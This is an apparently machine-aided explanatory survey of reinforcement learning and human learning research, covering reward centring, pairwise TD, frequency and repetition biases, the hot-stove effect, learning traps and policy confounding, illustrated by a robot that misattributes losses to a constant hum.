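Reward centring removes the offset at its source. The agent keeps a running estimate R̄ of its average reward and learns from r − R̄ instead of r:

δ = r − R̄ + γv′ − v

In the simple version, R̄ moves a small fraction β of the way towards each new reward. For the robot without a water sensor, R̄ approaches −0.2 and the hum's weight ends at 0 on average. If R̄ starts at 0 and β is 0.1, the weight first falls to about −0.19 near step 45, which is about 1% of the −20 it would otherwise have reached. At γ = 0.99, it then returns towards 0 with the same time constant as before, 1,000 steps.

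The simple estimate of average reward can be wrong when the agent learns about one policy while following another. Naik and colleagues tested this on a row of seven states, where the policy being learned about earned 0.25 per step. When the agent followed a different policy, going right 70% of the time, its estimate rose to about 0.5. An error of k in the estimate shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25.

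For this case they use value-based centring, which changes R̄ by a fixed multiple η of each change αδ in the value estimate. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) introduced the idea for agents that don't discount. On the seven states, it brought R̄ much closer to 0.25.

When the hum is the only cue, each error under value-based centring moves its weight and R̄ in the fixed ratio 1 to η, just as the hum and the intercept moved in the ratio of their learning rates. If both start at 0, the hum's weight ends at −0.2/(η + 1 − γ). With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is about −1.8, and R̄ stops at −0.18. The method therefore removes 91% of the hum's penalty, and the rest is permanent. In a table with many states, the remaining penalty is usually smaller because the updates to all the values contribute to R̄.

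Naik and colleagues ran their main experiment on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. They compared Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action in each state, with and without value-based centring, and measured the size of the highest action values in states the agent visited late in training:

| Agent | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
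|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 4.8 | 26.6 | 267.9 | 1,434.5 |
| Centred | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

In the earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues, agents on the same task levelled off at an average reward of about 2.6 per step. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives an offset of 260 at γ = 0.99, close to the value in the table. At γ = 0.999 it gives 2,600, so the uncentred agent had probably learned only a little over half of the offset after 80,000 steps. Only the uncentred agent's performance deteriorated at high γ. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward substantially changed the uncentred agent's learning but had little effect on the centred agent's.

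Naik and colleagues argue that an ordinary intercept would not give the same benefit, because its final weight depends on the other inputs and is learned at the same time as theirs. The robot illustrates the first reason, since its constant weight is −19.8 instead of −20 when it has a water sensor.

Centring also suits only tasks that never end. In a maze that gives a reward of -1 per step until the agent gets out, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to leave. Naik and colleagues say the nearest equivalent for tasks that end is the baseline used in policy updates, though it is not a close one.

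### Centring in deep networks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested value-based centring in larger networks on 15 simulated-robot tasks and six Atari games. They measured the reward each agent earned, not the weight of any constant cue. On the robot tasks, centring raised performance, measured relative to a random policy, by an average of 51% for the algorithm DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO.

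One task, Swimmer, inflates the SAC average. Its gain was 2,273%, and the average over the other 14 tasks is about 7%. In Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, the change was under 1% for all four algorithms.

Centring helped most when the offset was large. Wan and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which lowers each value by 10,000 at γ = 0.99. On a humanoid robot that returns to its starting position after a fall, this reduced DDPG's performance by 81% without centring and 2% with it. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on the same robot reduced performance by 75% without centring and 3% with it.

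In tasks where nothing ever reset the robot, a high γ could still reduce performance sharply. On a four-legged robot, TD3's performance fell by 66% with centring and 60% without. Wan and colleagues suggest that these tasks were too hard, since none of the algorithms solved them at γ = 0.99 either. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), which uses the simple version of centring, also reports declines at large γ in some tasks.

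The proof that the value-based version converges when values are stored in a table relies on R̄ changing in step with those values. In deep networks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026), updating R̄ with the usual TD error averaged over a batch can become unstable as the networks get deeper, and computing the error another way reduces the instability.

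Designers also have to adapt centring when transitions differ in length. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving agent that takes several steps to recover from a collision, and it treats the whole recovery as one transition. For a transition of L steps, the method subtracts the average reward multiplied by (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ), which is about 9.6 for ten steps at γ = 0.99.

### Comparing pairs of experiences

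Kobeissi and Berthier's second method, pairwise centred TD(0), removes the constant part from the cues as well as from the rewards. The agent draws two independent experiences, a and b, and learns from the difference between them:

Δwᵢ = α × ½(δᵃ − δᵇ) × (xᵢᵃ − xᵢᵇ)

A constant hum has x = 1 in both experiences, so the last bracket is 0 and the hum's weight never changes. Suppose a is a wet step, b is a dry one, and both weights are 0. Half the difference between the errors is −0.5, so the floor's weight falls by 0.05. Pairs with two wet steps or two dry ones change neither weight. Over many pairs, the floor's weight approaches −1.

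The pairwise method learns values only up to an unknown constant, but the limits that Kobeissi and Berthier proved for ordinary TD(0) hold for it with γ replaced by (1 − g)γ, where g, the spectral gap, measures how quickly the environment's future state stops depending on its current one. In their simulation g was about 0.145. At γ = 0.99 the leading factor of the limit on squared error, 1/(1 − γ)², is 10,000 for ordinary TD(0), and the corresponding factor for the pairwise method is about 42. Other terms change as well, so this ratio is not a measured speed-up. In the simulation, the pairwise method was significantly more accurate than standard TD(0), even when Kobeissi and Berthier ignored errors in the constant part for both. It also converged at γ = 1 and γ = 1.15, where an ordinary discounted sum would generally be infinite.

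These results apply to evaluating a fixed policy from independent samples. An agent learning from a continuous stream would need two independent streams. Kobeissi and Berthier leave open whether their proofs extend to methods that also choose actions.

### Removing the offset does not find the cause

One practical benefit of centring is that it can remove the penalty on the hum. At γ = 0.99, a robot with no water sensor and no centring values a humming corridor at −20 and a silent one at 0, even if both are wet equally often. With simple centring, it eventually values both at 0.

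But a weight of 0 reached in this way is no evidence that the cue is harmless. If the hum caused the losses by making the wheel controller fail at random on 20% of steps, the robot would receive the same pattern of rewards, R̄ would settle at −0.2, and the hum's weight would again end at 0. The pairwise method would keep the weight at its starting value whether or not the hum causes the losses, so a weight of −20 from earlier training would stay at −20.

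With a water sensor, simple centring even gives the harmless hum a positive weight. A dry step is now worth +0.2 because it is better than average, and the hum gets all the credit because it is the only cue present. The weights settle at +0.2 for the hum and −1 for the floor.

Centring also does not correct a spurious correlation. If the ventilation stops mainly at night, when the floors are drier, a robot without a water sensor still learns a negative weight for the hum under either simple or pairwise centring. Losses are more frequent than average when the hum is on, and subtracting the average does not remove that difference.

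## How the frequency of exposure changes learned values

The robot meets the hum more often than any other cue. Frequency alone can change a cue's learned value, because agents learn sooner about common cues and because some agents add up outcomes instead of averaging them. Both effects are easiest to see when the robot meets cues one at a time and each prediction error changes a single weight.

Suppose the robot sometimes hears a beep and sometimes a buzz, each with an average loss of 0.5. It has heard the beep 50 times and the buzz 5 times. Under the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weights that start at 0, the average weight after n encounters is −0.5(1 − 0.9ⁿ). That gives −0.50 for the beep and −0.20 for the buzz. The buzz's weight is less than half the size of the beep's only because the robot has heard the buzz less often. After 50 encounters, even a chime with an average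 loss of 0.3 would have a more negative weight than the buzz, and the robot would have to hear the buzz nine times in total before the buzz's weight became more negative than the chime's.

The lag keeps the rarer cue's weight closer to its starting value, so it doesn't always make that cue's penalty too small. If both weights started at −1, the buzz would be at −0.80 and the beep at −0.50. A designer can remove the lag by using a learning rate of 1 on the first encounter, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, which makes the weight equal to the plain average of the outcomes so far. The rare cue's weight is then right on average but varies more. If each encounter brings a loss of 1 or nothing, with equal chances, the weight's standard deviation is 0.22 after 5 encounters and 0.07 after 50.

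In animals, learning depends on the timing of encounters as well as their number. *A matter of time*, a short eLife piece on reward learning, notes that spacing out learning episodes is more effective than cramming them together. The delta rule, however, has no term for the time between encounters.

### Adding up instead of averaging

After enough encounters, a delta-rule learner's average weight for a cue no longer depends on how common the cue is, whereas a running total always does. Suppose one cue brings 20 losses of 1 in 100 encounters and another brings five in 10. The totals are −20 and −5, so a learner that adds up losses avoids the first cue. The averages are −0.2 and −0.5, so a learner that averages them avoids the second.

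Worthy, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning*, compare the delta rule with an accumulating rule called the decay rule, which they trace to Erev and Roth (1998). Both rules give each option a value v. When a person chooses an option and receives r, the two updates are

delta rule: v ← v + α(r − v)

decay rule: v ← Av + r

The delta rule does not change the values of options the person did not choose, whereas the decay rule reduces each of them from v to Av on every trial. A is the fraction of the old total that is kept, and lies between 0 and 1. The decay rule contains no prediction error.

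When A = 1, the value is a running total of outcomes. When A is below 1, the total levels off, on average, at p × r/(1 − A), where p is the share of trials on which the option appears in the record and r is its average outcome. Worthy and colleagues found an average A of 0.85 when they fitted the rule to people's choices. At that value, something present on every trial with an average loss of 0.2 settles at −0.2/0.15, or about −1.33. Something present on a tenth of trials with an average loss of 0.5 settles at about −0.33.

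Worthy and colleagues applied the decay rule to options, not to cues that occur together. If the robot used it for cues, the hum's weight would become much more negative than under the delta rule. Each wet run adds −1 to both the hum and the wet floor, a dry run adds nothing to either, and both totals fade at the same rate. If the two weights start at 0, they stay exactly equal, even with a perfect water sensor. Under the delta rule, the floor's weight gradually accounts for the losses, and the dry runs bring the hum's weight back up. This can't happen under the decay rule because it has no prediction shared between the cues.

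### Which rule do people follow?

The delta and decay rules predict different choices when one option has a higher average reward but another has been rewarded more often. Worthy and colleagues tested this with 33 university students. On 100 of 150 training trials, the students chose between option A, which gave a reward 65% of the time, and option B, which did so 35% of the time. On the other 50, they chose between C, at 75%, and D, at 25%. The students were then tested on new pairings, including A against C. A delta-rule learner should favour C because its average reward is higher, while a decay-rule learner should generally favour A because it has brought more rewards in total.

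The students chose C over A only 40% of the time, although they still received feedback during the test and could have learned that C was better. They chose C over B only 43% of the time, even though C paid off more than twice as often as B. The decay rule fitted 28 of the 33 students better than the delta rule, but neither rule fitted well. On a measure where 0 means no better than random guessing, the decay rule scored 0.22 and the delta rule 0.12.

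The delta rule could in principle produce the preference for A simply because the students had more practice with it. During training they chose A about 72 times and C about 35 times. With a learning rate of 0.01 and starting values of 0, the delta rule would give A a value of 0.33 and C a value of 0.22. Worthy and colleagues simulated learning rates in steps of 0.05, so they did not test rates this low. But the average rate they fitted to the students was 0.30, and at that rate 35 choices are plenty for C to reach its true average. Slow learning might explain the preference in an occasional student, but probably not in the group.

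People might also prefer A because they are more certain of its reward. In *Learning reward frequency over reward probability*, Don, Otto and colleagues (2019) again found that most participants preferred A to C. They compared models, including some that represent uncertainty, and those that learn cumulative reward explained the results best overall. In *The Rational Irrational*, a 2025 preprint, participants did a four-option task twice, once with the frequency of reward manipulated. The better learners showed the stronger frequency effect, so the bias does not seem to be a sign of poor learning.

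These experiments tested only rewards. The decay rule also predicts that people will avoid an option that has often led to losses, even if the average loss per choice is small. *Mirrored Prominent Deck B Phenomenon* (2012) offers some evidence on losses, using an inverted version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from decks that win and lose money. Frequent small losses outweighed rare large gains in people's choices, even when the deck made money overall. That study varied how often a deck lost, not how often people encountered it. A running total without decay would have favoured such a deck, so the players were not simply adding up their winnings, though the rare gains might fade from a total that decays quickly.

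People can also learn to value a feature that has no bearing on the outcome. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, the location of an option did not predict reward. Yet people were slightly more likely to choose a location again if it happened to have a better record, scored as +1 for each rewarded choice and −1 for each unrewarded one. A run of luck would also mislead an averaging learner, so this finding does not favour either rule.

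### Why frequent cues look like causes

Psychologists have studied a related error by asking people whether one thing causes another. In the usual task, a person sees a series of imaginary patients, some treated and some not, and then rates how well the treatment works. Recovery is equally likely with or without treatment, so the contingency ΔP is 0, but people still tend to credit the treatment. They credit it more when recovery is common (the outcome-density effect) and when the treatment is common (the cue-density effect).

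Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, measured the effects of treatment frequency and recovery frequency in the same 85 people. Each person saw four blocks of 40 patients and rated the treatment from 0 to 100 after each block. In two blocks, half the patients recovered and either 20% or 80% were treated. In the other two, half were treated and either 20% or 80% recovered. Although the treatment never worked, its average rating was 25 in the 20% blocks and 44 in the 80% blocks. The frequency of recovery had the greater influence. Two further experiments, with 96 and 97 people, found both effects again, and showing the recovery before the treatment made no significant difference.

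Unfinished delta-rule learning predicts both effects. Let the learner have an intercept and a weight for the treatment, both starting at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and code recovery as 1. If patients arrive at random with the frequencies that Shankar and colleagues used, the average weights after 40 patients are:

| Share treated | Share recovering | Treatment's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.06 |
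| 80% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.16 |

All four weights should be 0. The treatment gains weight early on because the intercept has not yet risen to the recovery rate. Each recovery therefore exceeds the prediction, and the correction raises the treatment's weight along with the intercept. The treatment gains more weight when recovery is more common, because the intercept has further to rise. It also gains more when treatment is more common, because the treatment is present for more of these corrections and there are fewer untreated patients to show how many would have recovered anyway. For losses, the weights are the same size but negative.

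The recovery rate multiplies the treatment's weight at every stage, so the two effects should reinforce each other. Raising the share treated from 20% to 80% adds 0.04 to the weight when 20% of patients recover and 0.18 when 80% do. An experiment by Blanco and colleagues, which Shankar and colleagues describe, offers some support for this. People judged whether something caused allergic reactions, which it did not. They blamed it more when reactions were frequent, and how often it appeared made a small difference, but only when reactions were frequent. Because an allergic reaction is a bad outcome, this experiment is closer than the medical task to the robot blaming the hum.

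None of these experiments included a treatment given to every patient, which would be the equivalent of a strictly constant hum. In the same model, with half the patients recovering, that treatment's weight would reach 0.25 and stay there, because the intercept and the treatment would split the recovery rate between them. The weights in the table would instead fade, and the 0.17 would be below 0.01 after 400 patients.

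People's ratings did not fade in this way in the experiment by Barberia and colleagues, and several other findings are also hard to reconcile with the account.

Double, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Causal illusions in the classroom*, asked 80 people to judge a useless teaching method from the results of 30 imaginary students. Two thirds of the students did well in one condition and one third in the other. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the method at 21 when good results were common and at −8 when they were rare. They also predicted each result before seeing it. They predicted more good results for students who had the new method (63% against 47%), but this gap was about the same in both conditions. Under the delta rule with a rate of 0.1, the gap should end up twice as large when good results are common, at 0.16 against 0.08. The ratings seem to reflect something that the predictions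 don't, although predictions of "high" or "low" are a crude measure of a learned value, and the data favoured no difference in the gap between conditions by only about four to one.

The illusion of causality also appears when people do not learn trial by trial. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) gave one group all the information in a summary table on a single screen. Explaining why a comparison with untreated patients matters reduced the illusion in that format but did not remove it. A weight that has not yet settled therefore cannot explain the error in this group.

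The relative size of the two density effects is less of a problem, but the delta rule doesn't reliably predict it either. At a learning rate of 0.1, the frequency of recovery changes the weight by 0.12 and the frequency of treatment changes it by 0.11. At a rate of 0.2, the changes are 0.06 and 0.08, which is the opposite order to the one Shankar and colleagues found.

Another possible explanation is that people count how often treatment and recovery occur together. In the blocks that Shankar and colleagues used, this happened 4 times at low frequency and 16 times at high frequency, whether they varied the frequency of treatment or of recovery. Someone who relied on that count would show both effects, and could do so from a table. If the count faded as in the decay rule, it would also level off, which fits ratings that stay steady as people see more patients. But people cannot be using this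 count alone. Chow and colleagues note that people reliably recognise a cue that prevents an outcome, and to do that they must also consider what happens without the cue. They make this comparison imperfectly. In another experiment by Double and colleagues, people who saw mostly good results judged the teaching method effective even though it made results worse.

### When repetition makes an option more attractive

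So far, frequent exposure to losses has made things look worse. Repeating a choice can have the opposite effect. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that people learn a bias towards whatever they have chosen before, regardless of how it turned out. After each choice, the bias B of every option on offer changes:

chosen option: B ← B + η(1 − B)

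other options: B ← B + η(0 − B)

Here η is a learning rate for repetition. The person then chooses according to v + B, the learned value plus the bias. Suppose the robot worked this way with η = 0.05, and that two routes in different buildings each gave an average reward of −0.5. It has taken one route 50 times and the other 5 times, and has never chosen an alternative in either building. The delta rule gives values of −0.50 and −0.20, which favours the less familiar route. The repetition biases are 0.92 and 0.23. Adding value and bias gives the familiar route a score of about 0.4 and the other a score close to 0, so the robot takes the familiar route.

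In one experiment by Wagner and colleagues, 49 people learned about two pairs of options, seeing one pair 50 times and the other 30 times. The better option in each pair gave a reward 70% of the time. When participants first had to choose between the two better options, 71% chose the one from the pair they had seen more often. In other groups, both pairs appeared equally often, but one contained a much worse alternative, so people had chosen its better option more consistently. Of the 94 people in the groups that saw the outcomes of both options, 73% then preferred that option to the equally good one from the other pair.

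A rule that adds up rewards could also explain the first result, since the option that people chose more often had also paid them more often. Wagner and colleagues tested several rival models that rescale rewards within a context, but none that adds them up. Losses can distinguish the two explanations, because each further loss lowers a running total while each further choice strengthens the repetition bias. Wagner and colleagues reanalysed experiments by Bavard and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred an option that lost money to one that made money. In every such case, people had chosen the losing option more often during learning, which favours repetition over a running total. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may have chosen those options often, and kept valuing them, for being the better of two bad ones. However, the link between past and later choices also held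 for pairs of options that were equally good relative to their alternatives.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people chose an option over several days of training, independently of how much reward it gave. Choosing an option more often in training led to stronger habits in the later test. Habit strength measured this way had little relation to value-based measures of habit. A second task gave no rewards, and its results led Nebe and colleagues to suggest that habits can form without reward.

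This kind of repetition bias applies to actions, and the hum is not an action. If the robot has taken a humming route many times, the bias favours that route but does not change the hum's weight. The robot could then keep taking the route out of habit while the hum kept its full penalty, and anyone who inferred the weight from the robot's choices would miss that penalty.

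## How avoidance and the agent's own policy preserve a false value

A robot that keeps using a humming route out of habit still collects evidence about it, but one that avoids the route collects none, so it keeps its false penalty, as the robot at the silent dock did.

The same thing can happen to a learner that only takes averages. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so its average reward is +0.2 per try. Doing nothing gives 0. The agent keeps a running average of the option's rewards and never chooses the option again once that average is below zero.

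The average is below zero exactly when the total is, and the total moves one step at a time, so the agent quits when the total first reaches −1. This is the gambler's-ruin problem, which asks how likely a gambler is to go broke when the odds are in the gambler's favour. Let x be the probability that the total ever falls one step below its present level. The next payoff is −1 with probability 0.4, and then it has already fallen. Otherwise the total rises by one and has to fall two steps, which has probability x². So

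x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because the total drifts upwards, some agents never fall below their starting point, which rules out 1. So two thirds of the agents, the ratio of 0.4 to 0.6, eventually abandon a good option.

Most agents that quit do so early: 40% of all agents quit after a single try, and almost half have quit by the third. On average, the agents that quit estimate the option's value at about −0.68. The remaining third go on to learn the correct value of +0.2. The agents all calculate correctly, and if each had to make 100 tries, their estimates would average +0.2.

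If the probabilities are reversed, so that the option loses 0.2 per try, every agent eventually abandons it. An agent that overestimates the option corrects its error because it keeps trying it, but an agent that underestimates the option stops trying it and so keeps its error.

This asymmetry is called the hot-stove effect, because a person who has been burned once may avoid the stove even when it is cold. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to character or culture.

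### What a little exploration changes

Requiring agents to try the option 20 times before they can quit lowers the share that eventually abandon it from 67% to 29%.

Occasional forced exploration does better, because it makes quitting reversible. Suppose the agent still tries the option on a random 5% of occasions while the option's average is below zero, and updates the average after each try. From a total of −1, the agent needs five tries on average to get back to 0 and resume using the option freely. At one try in 20 occasions, that takes about 100 occasions. The total may fall below zero again, but the agent goes through only two spells of avoidance on average, and every agent eventually uses the option for good. The drawback is that the agent also keeps sampling bad options. If an option loses 0.2 per try, the agent loses an average of 0.01 per occasion for as long as the exploration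 continues.

The robot at the silent dock can escape in the same way. It refuses dry deliveries because its hum weight of −0.14 outweighs the fee of 0.1, but each dry delivery would shrink that weight by a tenth. After four deliveries the weight would be about −0.09, and the robot would accept dry deliveries without being forced. If it explores on 5% of dry occasions, it would take about 80 occasions to make those four deliveries.

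Occasional exploration still leaves a bias for a while. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that estimates are too low on average even if a learner samples a disliked option less often rather than dropping it. In one example, payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The average of all its samples has an expected value of −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

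The bias arises because fewer samples follow a bad first impression than a good one, so the bad one keeps more weight in the average. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17, but if they average −1, one more sample brings it up only to −2/3. By Denrell's formula, taking five more samples after a bad start instead of one would reduce the bias from −0.141 to about −0.034. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

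Bayesian learning does not entirely avoid the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners who start from a correct prior and allow for the size of their sample are unbiased on average. But most of them still end up with estimates below the prior's mean if they sample more after a good start and if payoffs and prior both follow bell curves. The average is unbiased because a minority with accurate high estimates offsets the majority, whose estimates are slightly low.

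Denrell considers the experimental support for the hot-stove effect good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, say the effect is surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single random option. They went on to study a version in which options have several features, and this has proved much more robust.

### Learning traps

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. Participants saw cartoon bees that differed in four features, such as pattern (spots or stripes) and number of legs (two or six). Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two of the features, for example both spots and six legs, so one bee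 in four was dangerous.

In the 2018 task, some participants learned a bee's type only if they approached it. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 20% of the people in the task learned the two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on one feature and avoided, for example, every spotted bee. When participants also saw what would have happened if they had approached the bees they avoided, most learned the full rule.

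The false rule is attractive because it is correct on average. Half of the spotted bees are dangerous, so approaching one earns an average of (1 − 3)/2 = −1 point, and a person who looks only at spots is right to avoid them. Out of 16 bees, this person approaches eight friendly ones and earns 8 points, while the full rule would earn 12. But the person never gets stung and receives no feedback about the 4 missed points.

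Rich and Gureckis (2015) used simulations to find out which conditions produce this trap. They ran a standard model of category learning that gradually shifts its attention towards the features that seem useful, and they deducted 5 points for each sting. The model became trapped when it received feedback only on the bees it approached. It escaped when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, so a shortage of information was not the cause. It also escaped when its attention could not shift, although shifting attention was an advantage when the model received feedback on every bee. The trap came from combining selective attention with feedback that depended on the model's own choices.

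An experiment with 101 people in the same paper supported this. After 64 bees, people who had seen only the outcomes of their own approaches made the right choice on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for people who had seen every outcome. They also estimated that 36% of hives held dangerous bees, against 28% in the other group and a true figure of 25%, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

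Frequent losses seem to weaken the trap. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees cost 1 point and the special combination earned 3. Among people who got feedback only on approached bees, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high in the test as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues suggest that losses draw attention to the features. The hot-stove asymmetry is a simpler explanation and may also contribute. With the reversed payoffs, people with a one-feature rule approach too many bees and discover the mistake when they lose points. With the original payoffs, they approach too few and get no feedback on the bees they wrongly avoid.

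Once people are in the trap, more practice alone does little to free them. Budiono and colleagues gave trapped participants a second round of 64 trials, and in one experiment none of the 19 who worked alone found the full rule. Another 25 could see the choices, but not the payoffs, of a partner (actually a computer program) who followed the correct rule, and a third of them escaped. When the partner was instead trapped by the other relevant feature, over 90% of participants stayed trapped, even though the partner approached bees that they were wrongly avoiding. People seem to have to work out the rule behind someone's choices before they can learn from those choices.

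The trap can also keep a learner from noticing that the world has changed. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, changed the dangerous combination partway through the experiment without announcing it. For 21 people, the change affected only bees they were already avoiding. Nineteen of these people kept their old rule to the end, and none of the 21 noticed the change. In a second experiment, telling people to expect a change did not help.

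In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in this kind of task and learned its true structure better. Exploring can lose points, so an adult who plays safely may still earn more in the short run.

None of these experiments included a cue that was always present. Only some bees had spots, and the spots were half of the real cause, so trapped participants blamed a partial cause too much. If every bee had been spotted, avoiding spots would have meant avoiding all bees, much as the robot refused every delivery and stayed at the dock.

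### When the agent's own route creates the correlation

Even an agent that avoids nothing can distort its evidence. Suppose the robot habitually uses the humming corridor in the morning, just after the cleaners have mopped, and a quiet corridor in the afternoon. In both corridors, the floor is wet on half of the morning runs and a tenth of the afternoon runs. The robot's value estimate includes an intercept and the hum, but no water sensor or time of day. Its weights settle at −0.1 for the intercept and −0.4 for the hum. If it had the opposite habit, they would settle at −0.5 and +0.4. Whether the hum looks harmful or helpful therefore depends only on the robot's timetable.

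In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studies this problem as policy confounding, a term he and two colleagues introduced a year earlier. A policy affects both what the agent perceives and what rewards it gets, so it can make the two coincide even though neither causes the other. In Suau's opening example, an office robot usually fetches coffee by a direct corridor and goes to the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but comes back with a photocopy.

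His main example, Key2Door, is a corridor with seven locations, numbered 0 to 6. A key lies near one end and a door is at the other, beyond location 6. The agent perceives its location and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. Reaching the door with the key gives a reward of 1, reaching it without the key gives 0, and every step subtracts 0.01.

Training always starts at location 2. An agent that has learned the task fetches the key before heading for the door, so it always has the key when it reaches location 6. It can therefore ignore whether it has the key and follow the rule "at location 6, go right". Suau tests this by starting the agent at location 6 without the key. An agent that relies on location goes straight to the door and gets no reward.

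The correlation is strong from the beginning. The agent has the key on 83% of its visits to location 6 even when it moves at random, and on 99.9% when it picks the best action 90% of the time.

### Suau's theorem about the advantage

Suau asks whether the training signal can weaken this habit. In policy-gradient methods, the agent samples actions, then adjusts its policy to make each one more or less likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action in that state. It can also be the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the state's value as a baseline.

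In Suau's analysis, the agent represents the state by only some of what it perceives, for example by its location alone. The baseline is then an average over all the states that look the same in this representation. Write Q for the Q-value of a particular state and action, P for the probability of that pair given the representation, and Q̃ for the average Q-value of all the other pairs that share the representation. The baseline is an average that includes the pair itself, so it equals P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃. Subtracting this from Q gives the theorem:

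advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

A pair that makes up most of the agent's experience contributes most of its own baseline, so its advantage is small. A rare pair contributes almost nothing to the baseline and keeps nearly the full difference. Suau calculates the scores for going right at location 6 when the agent represents only its location:

| Best action chosen | Visits with key | Q-value, with key | Advantage, with key | Q-value, without key | Advantage, without key |
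|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every move to the door with the key strengthens the habit of going right by the same amount, however often the agent has already done it. A move to the door without the key scores 0, so it doesn't change the habit. With advantages, by the last row, the common move with the key barely strengthens the habit, while the rare move without the key weakens it strongly.

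The advantage shrinks about fiftyfold, from 0.305 to 0.006. The factor 1 − P explains only part of this, since it shrinks roughly sixfold, from about 0.58 to 0.10. The rest comes from Q̃, which rises because a better policy also recovers better from a wrong step.

### Why the baseline matters only in finite samples

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the direction of learning when averaged over all possible samples. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once, and an equal change to every score cancels out.

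For example, the table's first policy goes left or right with equal probability. With the key at location 6, going right has a Q-value of 1 and going left has a Q-value of 0.662. Suppose one number controls the choice, and raising it makes going right more likely. At even odds, ignoring the learning rate, a sampled move to the right raises that number by half the move's score, and a sampled move to the left lowers it by half the move's score.

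| Score used | Change after going right | Change after going left | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | +0.500 | −0.331 | +0.0845 |
| Advantage | +0.1525 | +0.0165 | +0.0845 |
| Q-value, all returns lowered by 2 | −0.500 | +0.669 | +0.0845 |

The averages are identical, but single samples differ. With raw Q-values, an agent that happens to go left becomes more likely to go left again, although going right is better. In the last row, both actions end in a loss, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat whichever action it took, even the better one. The advantages stay the same, because lowering every return by 2 also lowers the baseline by 2.

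A training batch may be far too small for such errors to cancel. When the agent picks the best action 80% of the time, it has the key on 99.7% of its visits to location 6. If we treat visits as independent, the agent has the key every time in 91% of batches with 32 such visits. It then grows more confident of going right, which makes the informative visits, those without the key, even rarer. Suau describes this as a vicious circle.

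To test the idea, Suau trained agents on Key2Door and two other small grid tasks using two policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, with ten random starting points for each set-up. Agents trained on Q-values did well in the original tasks but poorly in altered versions that forced them off their usual route. Agents trained on advantages did well in both. Suau also measured how much having the key changed each agent's choices in Key2Door, and found a larger change in the agents trained on advantages.

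Two more comparisons fit the finite-sample explanation. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the shrinking of common cases. With this rescaling, the agents failed the altered Key2Door task. Suau suspects that the rescaling is why PPO generalised badly in his earlier work, even though it used advantages. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the three tasks but had little effect in the third, a maze in which the agent has to remember a coloured signal.

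One of the tasks, Diversion, has a nearly constant cue. The agent moves along a grid with two rows and receives a penalty of 1 if it enters a red cell. Its best route never uses the bottom row, so once it has learned that route, its own policy keeps the input that indicates its row constant. After 10,000 training steps, the agent trained on Q-values ignored that input, and it did badly when a diversion forced it into the bottom row. This error is the reverse of penalising the harmless hum, because the agent ignored a cue that mattered.

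Suau's results come from three simple tasks that he and his colleagues had designed to expose policy confounding, and he draws no conclusions about more complex ones. The theorem assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from rewards the agent collected in the full state. If a network estimates them from the same reduced representation, the theorem no longer holds in its present form. Using advantages also does not guarantee that the agent will learn the real causes.

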